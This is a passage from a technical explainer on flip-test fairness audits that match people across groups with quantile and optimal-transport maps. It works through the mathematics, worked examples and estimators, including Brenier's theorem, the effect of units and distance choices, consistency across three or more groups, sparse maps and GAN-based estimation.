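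In the table, one arrest in $S'$ corresponds to two, three or four in $S$. The published explanation of the matching swaps the groups, describing people with one arrest in $S$ as the counterparts of people with two to four in $S'$.

### When the model tosses a coin

The coin toss makes part of the flipset arbitrary, as splitting ties at random does. Everyone in $S$ with one arrest has a counterpart with none, and a random half of these people flip. The auditor can report that each of them had a 50% chance of a worse label than their counterpart, but can't single out individuals.

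Random decisions also inflate gross flips. Suppose both groups had the arrest distribution of $S'$. Each person's counterpart would then have the same number of arrests, and the model would treat the groups identically. But a quarter of the people have one arrest, and the separate coin tosses for them and their counterparts would disagree half the time, so about 12.5% of the group would flip, half of them in each direction.

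This problem has become more common because language models often give different answers to the same input. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in AI agents that make clinical decisions by running each of sixteen invented patient cases ten times unchanged. Two runs of the same case led to different actions 8.7% of the time, and the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models.

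They also worked out how much a real difference in treatment adds. If the model accepts a person with probability $p$ and the counterpart with probability $q$, the two decisions disagree with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] + (p - q)^2.$$

The first term on the right is how often the model gives the same person different decisions, averaged over the two people. A real difference in treatment adds only the square of the difference between their acceptance probabilities. If the model accepts one person 50% of the time and the other 60% of the time, their decisions differ 50% of the time, and the difference in treatment accounts for only one percentage point of that. An ordinary level of gross flips therefore doesn't show that the model treats both groups alike.

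Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of the disagreements, since a model with no real difference should produce as many in one direction as in the other. This works for net flips, but it fails when a model favours some members of a group and harms others, because the opposite effects cancel. Auditors look at gross flips to find such cases. If the model decides at random, finding them requires the auditor to query each person and each counterpart many times and compare the two acceptance rates. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input needs only one query for each.

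### Equal records or equal ranks

Black and colleagues also ran the arrests example through FairTest, a tool that compares people with similar records. Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) designed it to help developers find "unwarranted associations" between a protected attribute and a program's output. FairTest starts with the whole population and splits it on the feature that gives the strongest average association within the resulting parts. It keeps splitting each part until the parts become too small or further splits no longer strengthen the association. It then checks the associations it found on a separate set of records.

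In a simulation of an online shop that gave discounts to customers living near a competitor's stores, 6% of both lower-income and higher-income customers across the United States paid the high price. But the tool found that among white Californians, 8% of lower-income customers paid it, compared with 4% of higher-income customers.

Tramèr and colleagues form subgroups only from feature values, such as state or age. If subgroups could contain any chosen people, one made up of high-earning women and low-earning men would show a perfect association between sex and income. A flipset has a similar weakness, because its members are selected for having different decisions from their counterparts. This difference proves nothing, so the auditor has to look at the flipset's size and at what its members have in common.

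On the arrests data, FairTest reported a correlation between group and label of 0.25 to 0.29 for the whole population, and a weaker one in every subgroup it tried. This is because the model treats people with equal arrest records equally. It labels everyone with two or more arrests high risk, and everyone with exactly one arrest has the same chance of that label. Among people with at most one arrest, it labels 21% of $S$ and 17% of $S'$ high risk, but only because members of $S$ in this subgroup are more likely than members of $S'$ to have one arrest.

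FairTest therefore shows whether the model treats people with the same record differently, while the flip test shows how much the model's use of the record disadvantages members of one group compared with people of the same rank in the other.

Black and colleagues advise deciding for each feature whether to compare only people who are alike on it. If prior arrests strongly predict reoffending, it makes sense to compare people with similar numbers of arrests. If the model relied on a feature unrelated to crime, comparing only people who are alike on it would be harder to defend. Arrests can fall between these cases. If the police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, two people from different groups with the same conduct will have different records, and comparing people with equal records treats the extra arrests as if they were extra crimes.

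Neither tool can determine which case applies. A developer using FairTest can name "explanatory" features on which it is acceptable to treat people differently, and the tool then compares only people with the same values for those features. Tramèr and colleagues relate this to business necessity in US law, under which an employer may defend a disparity that arises from a fundamental need of the business. With a flip test, the auditor makes the same judgment after seeing the flips.

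A third approach is to adjust some features and hold the others fixed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) divides the inputs of a hiring system into merit features, such as education, and protected attributes with their close proxies. The audit sets the protected attributes and proxies to values typical of the advantaged group, leaves the merit features alone and checks whether the decision changes. In tests on census data, correcting the flagged decisions brought the groups closer together but not to parity, because the merit features were themselves correlated with group membership. Classifying a feature as merit therefore means accepting the disparity that comes through it. The adjusted people also don't follow group 1's distribution, since they all receive the same baseline values, so the changed decisions need not add up to the parity gap.

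### Testing within each true outcome

To test equalized odds instead of demographic parity, the auditor matches people within each true outcome, pairing qualified women with qualified men and unqualified women with unqualified men. The proof above applies to each class separately, so net flips among qualified people equal the difference between the acceptance rates of qualified women and qualified men. The same holds for unqualified people.

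In the earlier hiring example that met equalized odds but not demographic parity, a single map gives net flips of −21%, while separate maps for each class give zero. Gross flips within a class can still be large, which would mean that the model treats some qualified women worse than their qualified counterparts and others better.

This version requires knowing the true outcome, and an employer rarely learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done. It also inherits any bias in how the outcome was recorded. Black and colleagues tried it on the Strategic Subject List, arrest records that Chicago collected to predict who would be involved in a violent crime. They trained their own model and deliberately made it rely on narcotics arrests, which are more common among the black people in the data.

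People counted as truly low risk if they scored below a threshold in the city's own risk model, so the test compared the biased model with another model, not with what people later did. Among these people, 499 black subjects received a high-risk label while their white counterparts received a low-risk one, and nobody flipped the other way.

### Mapping in both directions

An auditor can also map group 1 to group 0. If the two maps are exact inverses, they produce the same pairs, so the women's negative flipset and the men's positive flipset make up equal shares of their groups. When the groups differ in size, the auditor should compare shares instead of counts.

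Learned maps are not exact inverses of each other, so running the test in both directions helps check them. In the hiring example, the map from women to men produced 715 pairs in which the model hired only the man and 1,215 in which it hired only the woman, which implies a gap of 5 percentage points in the women's favour. The map from men to women produced 774 and 1,075 such pairs, which implies a gap of 3 points. The second gap matches the difference between the hiring rates, which were 30% for women and 27% for men.

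The two directions agreed less well on the Chicago data. Under the map from black to white subjects, 1,290 black people (3.1%) received a worse label than their white counterparts. Under the reverse map, 815 white people (4.9%) received a better label than their black counterparts. Black and colleagues considered the two directions consistent overall, and both do show a model that disfavours black subjects, but the rate under the reverse map is more than 50% higher.

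Among the people whom the city's model rated high risk, mapping in the two directions gives contradictory results. Mapping the 5,335 black subjects to white ones put 216 at a disadvantage and 102 at an advantage, a net disadvantage of about 2%. Mapping the white subjects to black ones put 190 at a disadvantage and none at an advantage, a net disadvantage of about 30%. Black and colleagues attribute this to having too few white subjects in that class, a little over 600, to learn a good map. The auditor can find out which direction is wrong without a map by counting how many people in each group the model labels high risk and comparing the difference with the net flips.

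## Matching people on several features, and why the map is hard to read

Matching by rank works with a single feature because that feature puts people in order. Most models use several features. The hiring example has two, and the Chicago records that Black and colleagues audited have eight. Suppose one woman has 8 years of experience and a test score of 60, and another has 6 years and a score of 70. Neither ranks above the other until somebody decides how many test points a year of experience is worth. The auditor still needs a transport map, but it now has to reproduce both the spread of each feature among men and the relationships between the features. Many maps do this, and who flips depends on which one the auditor uses.

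### A valid map can flip nobody or everybody

Let $x_1$ be a person's experience and $x_2$ their test score, both in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that in both groups the two features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Their joint distribution is then $N(0, I)$, where 0 is the mean and $I$ is the covariance matrix, with variances of 1 on its diagonal and covariances of 0 off it. On a scatter plot, each group forms a round cloud.

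If women's and men's features form the same round cloud of points, every rotation of the cloud about its centre is a transport map from women to men, because it leaves the cloud unchanged. De Lara and Ganassali use this case to show that there can be infinitely many transport maps between two groups.

Suppose the model accepts everyone with $x_1 > 0$, which is half of each group. If the map rotates the cloud by $\theta$ degrees, a woman flips when the rotation moves her across the line $x_1 = 0$. These women fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\theta$, so they make up $2\theta/360$ of the group. In one wedge the model accepts the woman and rejects her counterpart, and in the other it does the reverse.

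| Turn | Gross flips | Net flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0% |
| 45° | 25% | 0% |
| 90° | 50% | 0% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The half turn matches a woman with a lot of experience and a high score to a man with little experience and a low score. It meets the transport condition exactly, and everybody flips even though the two groups are identical and the model treats them identically.

*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* mentions another valid but useless matching, which pairs each person with a random member of the other group. In this example, random matching would flip half the women. The paper recommends optimal transport because it is justifiable and can be computed.

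### The map with the least movement

Optimal transport adds a second condition, that people should move as little as possible in total. Gaspard Monge posed this problem in 1781. For squared distance, the task is to find the transport map $T$ that solves

$$\min_{T_{\#}\mu_0 = \mu_1} \; E\big[\lVert X - T(X)\rVert^2 \mid S = 0\big],$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the square root of the summed squared differences on each feature. For two identical groups, the solution leaves everyone where they are, so nobody flips. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, compare this choice to Occam's razor, because it assumes the simplest change that turns one group into the other.

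Brenier's theorem, which Yann Brenier proved in 1991 and Cuesta and Matrán had proved in 1989, describes the solution. If group 0 has a density and both groups have finite variances, exactly one map solves the problem, apart from changes that affect a zero share of people. This map is the gradient of a convex function. A convex function of two features looks like a bowl over the plane, and its gradient at a point lists its slopes in the two feature directions:

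$$T(x) = \nabla\varphi(x) = \left(\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x_1}, \frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x_2}\right).$$

With one feature, $T$ is the slope of a convex function. That slope never decreases, so $T$ never reverses the order of two people and must be the quantile map.

Robert McCann added in 1995 that only one gradient of a convex function can carry group 0 onto group 1. We can therefore confirm that a proposed transport map is optimal by showing that it is the gradient of a convex function, without comparing it with other maps. The density condition excludes yes/no features and counts. For these, the best matching may have to split a person among several counterparts, as it did with ties on one feature.

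A gradient's matrix of partial derivatives is also symmetric, as Fernandes Machado and colleagues point out. If an extra unit of experience raises the counterpart's score by 0.3, then an extra unit of score raises the counterpart's experience by 0.3. The quarter turn lacks this symmetry. It sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(-x_2, x_1)$, so more experience raises the counterpart's score but a higher score lowers the counterpart's experience. The symmetry comes from the mathematics of squared distance, not from any fact about careers or tests.

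### Why checking pairs is not enough

On one feature, we reached the best matching by swapping counterparts whenever two pairs crossed. With several features, a matching can survive every two-person swap and still be far from the best. The condition that replaces "never reverse the order" is cyclical monotonicity. For any people $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ in group 0, with $x^{(m+1)}$ meaning $x^{(1)}$ again,

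$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert x^{(i)} - T(x^{(i)})\rVert^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert x^{(i+1)} - T(x^{(i)})\rVert^2.$$

If any group of people pass their counterparts around in a circle, the total squared distance between people and their counterparts never falls. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar showed that maps with this property are essentially the gradients of convex functions.

Suppose three women are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the map is the quarter turn. Their counterparts are at 90, 210 and 330 degrees, and the total squared distance is 6. Swapping the counterparts of any two women leaves the total at 6. But if each woman's counterpart is reassigned to the next woman round the circle, every woman is 30 degrees from her new counterpart and the total drops to about 0.8.

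### Two groups that differ only in correlation

Now suppose that experience and scores are still unrelated among women but have a correlation of 0.6 among men. Each feature on its own still has the same standard normal distribution in both groups. If an auditor matched people on each feature separately, with two quantile maps, every woman would keep her own values and nobody would flip under any model. The two maps together are not a transport map from women to men, because they don't reproduce the men's correlation.

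The omission matters for a model that uses both features. Suppose the model accepts people with $x_1 + x_2 > 2$. It accepts 7.9% of women and 13.2% of men, because men more often have both strong experience and strong scores. Matching on each feature separately gives zero net flips, so it misses the entire gap of 5.3 percentage points.

For normal distributions, the optimal map has an exact formula. If group 0 has mean $m_0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, and group 1 has mean $m_1$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_1$, then

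$$T(x) = m_1 + A(x - m_0), \qquad A = \Sigma_0^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1\,\Sigma_0^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_0^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric positive matrix whose square is $\Sigma$. With one feature, $A$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations, which was 20/10 in the earlier map $60 + 2(x - 50)$.

In the present example both means are zero and $\Sigma_0 = I$, so $A$ is the square root of the men's covariance matrix. For unit variances and a correlation of $r$, Fernandes Machado and colleagues give the off-diagonal entry as $a = \sqrt{(1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2})/2}$ and the diagonal entry as $\sqrt{1 - a^2}$. With $r = 0.6$, these are 0.316 and 0.949:

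$$T(x_1, x_2) = (0.949\,x_1 + 0.316\,x_2,\;\; 0.316\,x_1 + 0.949\,x_2).$$

After the move, each feature has variance $0.949^2 + 0.316^2 = 1$ and the two features have covariance $2 \times 0.949 \times 0.316 = 0.6$, so the moved women have the men's distribution. The map is also the gradient of the convex function $0.474x_1^2 + 0.316x_1x_2 + 0.474x_2^2$, so by Brenier's theorem no other transport map has a smaller average squared distance.

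Under this map, the model that accepts $x_1 + x_2 > 2$ disfavours women whose values sum to more than 1.58 but no more than 2. They make up 5.3% of women, so the flip test recovers the gap that matching each feature separately missed.

Each new value combines both old values. A woman at $(1, 0)$, with above-average experience and an average score, goes to $(0.949, 0.316)$. Some men have values very close to $(1, 0)$, but the map does not send her to them. It minimizes the group's total movement, and the women would not acquire the men's correlation if they all kept their original values.

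This mixing can produce flips that are hard to interpret. Suppose the model uses only test scores and accepts everyone with $x_2 > 0$. It accepts half of each group, so demographic parity holds. A woman flips if $x_2$ and $0.316x_1 + 0.949x_2$ have different signs. The two lines where these expressions equal zero meet at 18.4 degrees, so by the wedge argument $18.4/180 = 10.2\%$ of women flip, half in each direction.

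A one-feature flip test on scores would find no flips. The extra 10.2% comes entirely from matching on experience, which this model ignores. Women with a lot of experience have counterparts with higher scores than their own, and women with little experience have counterparts with lower ones. It is hard to call these flips discrimination by the model, so an auditor who reports gross flips should also report which features went into the matching.

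### Units and the choice of distance

With two features, the units determine how large a difference in experience counts as much as a given difference in scores. Suppose the auditor records experience on a scale that doubles all its values. A change in experience now costs four times as much in squared distance. The best map therefore changes experience less and creates the men's correlation mainly by changing scores. Converted back to the old scale, it becomes

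$$T(x_1, x_2) = (0.992\,x_1 + 0.124\,x_2,\;\; 0.496\,x_1 + 0.868\,x_2).$$

This is still an exact transport map. For the model that accepts $x_2 > 0$, gross flips rise from 10.2% to 16.5%. The model rejects a woman at $(1, -0.5)$ and her previous counterpart at $(0.791, -0.158)$, but it accepts her new counterpart at $(0.930, 0.062)$. She now flips, even though she, the men and the model have not changed.

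| Experience values multiplied by | Gross flips | Counterpart's score for the woman at $(1, -0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0% | −0.372 |
| 1 | 10.2% | −0.158 |
| 2 | 16.5% | 0.062 |
| 10 | 20.3% | 0.193 |

As the multiplier grows, gross flips approach 20.5% and the map approaches the sequential map, which matches people one feature at a time, here starting with experience. The flips disappear as the multiplier shrinks towards zero. Net flips are zero throughout, so a check against the acceptance rates would not reveal that the scale had changed.

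Auditors usually deal with units by standardizing. Black and colleagues rescaled every feature in the Chicago data to mean 0 and variance 1. For US census data, Kulinski and Inouye scaled the features by the men's means and standard deviations before grouping similar people. These conventions are reasonable, but each is still a choice about how much a feature counts. If experience has a standard deviation of 2 years among women and 4 among men, a year counts for twice as much on the women's scale as on the men's. Standardizing also treats one standard deviation of hair length as equal to one of experience, which a hiring expert might reject. Kulinski and Inouye warn that the results can mislead when the features are not scaled as the reader expects.

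An auditor can repeat the test under several defensible scales and see who flips under all of them. In the example, each flipset in the table contains the ones above it, so the 4.0% of women who flip at a multiplier of 0.5 also flip at every larger multiplier shown. The finding is firmer for them than for the other women who flip at 2.

The choice of distance can also change who is matched with whom. Brenier's theorem concerns squared straight-line distance, but Black and colleagues used the squared $L_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute differences before squaring. Suppose there are women at $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 1)$ and men at $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$. The total squared straight-line distance is smallest when the woman at $(0, 0)$ is matched with the man at $(2, 2)$, but the total squared $L_1$ distance is smallest when she is matched with the man at $(3, 0)$.

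| Pairing | Total squared straight-line distance | Total squared $L_1$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ with $(2,2)$, and $(4,1)$ with $(3,0)$ | 10 | 20 |
| $(0,0)$ with $(3,0)$, and $(4,1)$ with $(2,2)$ | 14 | 18 |

Matching by straight-line distance gives the pairing in the first row, and matching by $L_1$ distance gives the one in the second, because $L_1$ distance is larger than straight-line distance when two features change at once. If the model accepts people whose second feature is at least 1, both women flip under the first pairing and neither flips under the second.

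Black and colleagues acknowledge that there are "no easy answers" about who counts as similar. They chose the squared $L_1$ distance because it gave reliable results in their experiments, and they note that their method works with any cost function that suits the setting. In an audit that someone may contest, the auditor needs to justify this choice with a reason specific to the setting. For example, a hiring expert could say how many test points offset a year of experience.

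### What the auditor can no longer tell people

When matching uses one feature, a woman can check her counterpart by counting. In the example with correlation 0.6, the auditor could tell a woman at $(1, -0.2)$, "Your score is slightly below average. Your counterpart's is slightly above, because you have more experience than most women, and men with more experience tend to score higher." She could understand this explanation, but she couldn't get her counterpart's score, 0.126, by counting. She would need the men's covariance matrix and its square root, or she would have to trust the auditor's software.

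A counterpart's score depends on the woman's experience as well as her score, so no single curve links the two scores. Women who score −0.2 have counterparts who score −0.506, −0.190 or 0.126, depending on whether their experience is −1, 0 or 1. The map can also reverse the order of two people on a feature. A woman at $(0, 0)$ scores higher than the woman at $(1, -0.2)$, but her counterpart scores 0, while the other woman's counterpart scores 0.126.

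With eight features, as in the Chicago data, even a map between normal distributions needs an eight-by-eight matrix with 36 distinct entries. For other distributions, the matrix changes from person to person. Fernandes Machado and colleagues write that a formula for the optimal map is generally unavailable without extra assumptions such as normality, and that the method's results are usually hard to interpret. Most auditors therefore have to estimate the map numerically.

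The difficulty disappears when the features are independent within each group, because the optimal map is then a quantile map on each feature. The same is true whenever separate increasing changes to each feature can turn group 0 into group 1. De Lara and Ganassali prove that, for groups with densities, the optimal map and the sequential map agree only in this case. For example, if both groups are normal, with different means and spreads but the same correlation of 0.6 between experience and scores, the auditor can draw one curve per feature, and the choice of units does not affect the matching.

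Comparing the groups' rank correlations for each pair of features is therefore useful before choosing a map. If the correlations differ, separate quantile maps will not reproduce group 1. Separate maps may still fail when the correlations are the same, because the groups can differ in other ways, such as how often people are at the top on both features.

### Three or more groups

Protected attributes such as race often have more than two values. Quantile maps on one feature stay consistent across all the groups because each person keeps the same rank. Optimal maps on several features have no such shared rank, so mapping someone from group A directly to group C can give a different counterpart than mapping them through group B.

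Suppose the two features are jointly normal with mean zero in all three groups. In A, they are independent, each with variance 1. In B, they are independent, but experience has variance 4. In C, each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. Consider a woman in A at $(1, 0)$.

The direct map from A to C sends her to $(0.949, 0.316)$, as before. The map from A to B doubles experience and sends her to $(2, 0)$. The formula for normal distributions then gives the map from B to C as

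$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (0.489\,x_1 + 0.210\,x_2,\;\; 0.210\,x_1 + 0.908\,x_2),$$

which sends $(2, 0)$ to $(0.978, 0.419)$. A model that accepts scores above 0.4 rejects her direct counterpart and accepts the one she reaches through B.

Each step is optimal, but the combined map is not. An optimal map is the gradient of a convex function, so its matrix must be symmetric, and the combined map's off-diagonal entries are 0.210 and 0.419. If the auditor continues from C back to A with the optimal map, the woman lands at $(0.994, 0.110)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The round trip rotates all of group A by 6.3 degrees. A model that accepts scores above 0 would then give 3.5% of A a different decision after the round trip than before it.

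With two groups this cannot happen, because the optimal map from group 1 to group 0 is the inverse of the one from group 0 to group 1. De Lara and Ganassali list some families of three or more groups that also avoid the problem, such as those in which every map applies a separate increasing function to each feature. In other cases, an audit should state each comparison directly. If someone in A is matched to a person in B, who is matched to a person in C, the audit should not present all three as counterparts of one another.

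### Ranks on several features

Statisticians have extended ranks to several features, which restores consistency across groups. The Monge-Kantorovich approach begins with a reference distribution that nobody in the data belongs to. A person's rank is the point in the reference to which the optimal map from her group sends her. Two people in different groups are counterparts if they have the same rank. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the optimal maps from the two groups to the reference, the matching is

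$$T(x) = R_1^{-1}(R_0(x)),$$

which has the same form as $F_1^{-1}(F_0(x))$. Because every group uses the same reference, going through a third group makes no difference. The auditor has to solve one transport problem per group.

The reference for centre-outward ranks is a ball of radius 1, in which directions and distances from the centre are both spread evenly. The length of a person's rank shows how far out she is in her group, and its direction shows in which way she is unusual. In the group with independent standard normal features, a woman at $(1.2, 1.2)$ is further from the centre than 76% of women, in the direction of high experience and high scores. A woman at $(-1.2, -1.2)$ is equally far out in the opposite direction. An auditor can explain this, but the 76% measures how unusual a woman is, not how well qualified.

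Another reference is the square (or cube, with more features) in which every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the features are independent, the woman at $(1.2, 1.2)$ has rank (88%, 88%), her ordinary percentile on each feature. If they are correlated, the two numbers are no longer ordinary percentiles, and the rank again has no simple explanation.

The matching depends on the reference. If group A is the reference for the three groups above, the woman at $(1, 0)$ in A has the counterpart $(0.949, 0.316)$ in C. If group B is the reference, her counterpart is $(0.978, 0.419)$. Both choices of reference give matches that are consistent across all three groups. With one feature, any reference with a density gives the same quantile map.

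De Lara and Ganassali conclude that the optimal map is not automatically the right way to extend rank matching to several features. The optimal map keeps the property of least movement, the reference method keeps a kind of rank, and the sequential map keeps ordinary ranks within successive comparisons. Others therefore can't reproduce a match if the auditor says only that the counterpart has "the same rank".

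### Simplified maps and their cost

Several researchers have tried to make transport maps readable by restricting their form. Kulinski and Inouye note that an unrestricted optimal map can be arbitrarily complex. To explain to a human operator how a dataset had changed, they proposed two kinds of simpler map. A $k$-sparse map changes at most $k$ features. A $k$-cluster map sorts people into $k$ clusters and moves everyone in a cluster by the same amount.

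The clustering method first computes the optimal matching between two samples and then groups the matched pairs. In the census data, it mapped men to women using age, years of education and whether income exceeded $50,000. On average, women were about 20 percentage points less likely to have a high income. With four clusters, the difference was concentrated among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the high-income share was nearly 100% for the men and 38% for the women matched to them.

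This is a useful summary of how the groups differ but a poor source of counterparts. Moving a man from that cluster changes his income indicator from 1 to about 0.38, a value no real person has. Two nearly identical men on opposite sides of a cluster boundary also move by different amounts. A flip test using these counterparts would query the model about people who could not exist, a problem Black and colleagues used transport to avoid.

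Kulinski and Inouye measure what a simple map loses with a score called PercentExplained. Let $W^2$ be the squared Wasserstein distance between two groups, which is the average squared distance under the best possible matching. Then

$$\text{PercentExplained} = 1 - \frac{W^2(\text{moved group 0},\ \text{group 1})}{W^2(\text{group 0},\ \text{group 1})}.$$

A score of 100% means the moved group has exactly group 1's distribution, and 0% means the map has brought the groups no closer. Simple maps can score far below 100%. In a comparison of the words in online comments about women and about men, changing the ten most useful words explained 16.8% of the difference. Adding the same constant to each word's count in every comment explained only 2.8%.

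In the example with correlation 0.6, the two groups have equal averages, so a map that adds a constant to each feature changes nothing and scores 0%. A 1-sparse map that changes only test scores, using the second coordinate of the optimal map, sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1,\ 0.316x_1 + 0.949x_2)$. It scores 75%, and the auditor only has to explain one change per person, but the moved women's two features have a correlation of 0.32 instead of 0.6.

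For the model that accepts $x_1 + x_2 > 2$, 10.9% of the simplified counterparts pass, compared with 13.2% of actual men. Net flips are −3.0%, while the demographic parity gap is −5.3 points, so the simplified test misses more than two-fifths of the gap. As Kulinski and Inouye point out, PercentExplained shows how much of the difference between the groups is missing, but not which part. An auditor who uses a simplified map should compare the counterparts' acceptance rate with group 1's actual rate.

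Cuturi, Klein and Ablin (2023), in *Monge, Bregman and Occam*, let the changed features vary from person to person. They add a penalty to the squared distance, for example

$$c(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - y\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_j |x_j - y_j|.$$

Because the penalty applies to even a tiny change, the map changes a feature only when the benefit is large enough. One woman's counterpart might differ from her only in experience, and another's only in test score, so both differences would be easy to state.

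In principle, the best map under this cost still reproduces group 1 exactly. But as $\gamma$ grew, the estimated maps made fewer changes and matched the target group less well, until they moved nobody. In simulations, the penalty helped greatly when few of the features really differed, and hardly at all when nearly all of them did. In another test, which mapped untreated cancer cells to drug-treated cells using about 34,000 genes, the method could leave most genes unchanged with a similar overall error.

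A drug could plausibly affect few genes, but men and women, or people of different races, are less likely to differ on only a few of the features in a hiring or credit record. If the groups differ a little on many features, a sparse map hides most of those differences, including any that the model uses. The parameter $\gamma$ is another setting that can change who flips.

Chen, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Displacement-Sparse Neural Optimal Transport*, apply a similar penalty while training a neural network to approximate the map. They report the same trade-off, with greater sparsity leaving the moved group further from the target. When there are few features, their method adjusts the strength of the penalty during training to balance sparsity against closeness to the target. When there are many, it caps the number of features that can change and looks for the map that comes closest to the target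 under that cap. A fixed cap would let an auditor guarantee that each explanation involves at most, say, three features, but the counterparts would not follow group 1's distribution.

*Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) explains the Wasserstein distance between the groups rather than the map. Its method divides that distance among subgroups, features or combinations of features. In the example with correlation 0.6, the squared distance is 0.205, and a simple split by feature assigns half to experience and half to scores. This could help an auditor decide which features to examine first, but it would not identify the counterpart of the woman at $(1, -0.5)$ or explain why the model treats him differently.

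## Estimating the map and checking it

With one feature, an auditor can estimate the quantile map by sorting the two groups' records. With several features, the auditor has to choose among estimators of the optimal-transport map. The choice matters because a flip test runs the model on the estimated counterparts, so an error in the map can produce a flip even when the model treats both groups alike.

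### Matching the two samples exactly

If the two samples are the same size, the Hungarian algorithm or a linear-programming solver can find the exact one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the sample size, so a sample twice as large takes about eight times as long. Memory is also a limit. The Chicago data that Black and colleagues audited contain 41,560 black and 16,465 white subjects, so a table of costs for every possible pair would have 684 million entries and take up about 5.5 gigabytes. Newer solvers need less memory. The one in *Log-Averaged Mirror Prox for Fast, Large-Scale Optimal Transport in Linear Space* (2025) runs on graphics processors, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of people.

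With exact matching, every counterpart is a real person, and net flips equal the demographic parity gap in the samples. But if the groups differ in size, some people have several weighted partners. Many methods replace these with their weighted average, which may not correspond to any real person. *Deep Barycentric Regression for Optimal Transport Map Estimation and Its Statistical Optimality* (Kim, Kong and Kim, 2026) gives an example where everyone in group 0 has the value 0 and group 1 is split evenly between −1 and 1. The average partner is 0, which nobody in group 1 has. A model that rejects values near 0 and accepts the rest would reject this average partner but accept both real ones. The auditor can avoid this problem by running the model on each partner and averaging the decisions instead of the features.

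Exact matching also gives no counterpart to anyone outside the sample, as Hütter and Rigollet (2019) point out in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*. The simplest remedy is to give a new applicant the counterpart of the most similar woman in the sample. But two nearly identical applicants can then have very different counterparts if each is closest to a different woman.

### The neural network in the original test

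Black and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks with opposing objectives. The generator $G$ turns a woman's features into those of a counterpart. The critic $D$ assigns a score to any set of features. Training adjusts the critic to give low scores to real men and high scores to the generator's outputs, and adjusts the generator to produce outputs with low scores. To find a map with little movement, Black and colleagues added the transport cost $c$ to the generator's loss:

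$$L_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} D(G(x)) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{x} c(x, G(x)).$$

They proved that, among generators that reproduce the men's sample exactly, the one with the lowest loss is the exact optimal-transport map for any $\lambda > 0$. The first term of the loss is the same for all such generators, so their losses differ only in the cost term.

Real training never reproduces the men exactly, so the value of $\lambda$ matters. Suppose that one feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 0 for women and 2 for men. Suppose also that the critic's score can change by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and that the generator adds a constant $s$ to each woman's value. The best critic then separates the moved women from the men by $2 - s$, so the generator minimizes

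$$(2 - s) + \lambda s^2.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.25 or less, the best shift is the correct one, $s = 2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the best shift is $s = 1$, which moves the women only halfway to the men. A model that accepts values above 1 passes 15.9% of women and 84.1% of men, so the true gap is 68.3 percentage points. It passes only 50% of the halfway counterparts, so the flip test finds half of the gap.

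A very small $\lambda$ creates the opposite problem. The loss is then nearly the same for the optimal map as for other transport maps, such as the rotations that flip people for no reason. Black and colleagues used values between 0.00005 and 0.0005, choosing one for each audit by comparing the validation statistics described below.

De Lara and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the network approaches the true map as the sample grows. Tests of other networks with opposing objectives show that this can be a problem. When Kim and colleagues compared nine estimators on a two-feature problem with a known optimal map, the error of one such network stayed at about 2.6 whether it learned from 500 or 10,000 people. Another such network worked on two-feature problems but diverged on image data with 4,096 features.

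### An interpolation that converges

De Lara and colleagues proposed an estimator with a guarantee. It extends the exact matching to new people and remains the gradient of a convex function, which is the property that identifies an optimal map. The construction has four steps.

1. Match two samples of equal size exactly, and number the people so that $x_i$ in group 0 has the counterpart $y_i$ in group 1.
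2. Find numbers $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_n$ and the largest possible $\varepsilon_0$ such that $x_i \cdot (y_i - y_j) \geq \psi_i - \psi_j + 2\varepsilon_0$ for every pair $i \neq j$.
3. Define the convex function $\tilde\varphi(x) = \max_i \{x \cdot y_i - \psi_i\}$. Its gradient at $x$ is the $y_i$ that attains the maximum, so everyone in a region around $x_i$ has the counterpart $y_i$.
4. Smooth the jumps between regions by replacing $\tilde\varphi$ with $\varphi_n(x) = \min_z \{\tilde\varphi(z) + \lVert z - x\rVert^2/(2\varepsilon_0)\}$. The estimated counterpart of $x$ is the gradient of $\varphi_n$.

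With one feature, the estimated map rises in steps. In the example of five women and five men, it matches both the woman with 5 years of experience and a new woman with 5.3 years to a man with 11 years. Linear interpolation would give the new woman a counterpart with 11.6 years.

The formula is sure to reproduce the matched pairs if all of group 1's points lie within distance 1 of the origin, so the auditor should shift and shrink those points first and undo the change at the end. In the five-person example, if we centre the men's experience at zero without shrinking it, the formula maps the woman with 4 years to 10 years instead of her matched counterpart's 9.

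The method has no settings to tune. Building the map takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size, the same order as the matching. Mapping each new person then requires a small optimization, and every step compares her with the whole sample.

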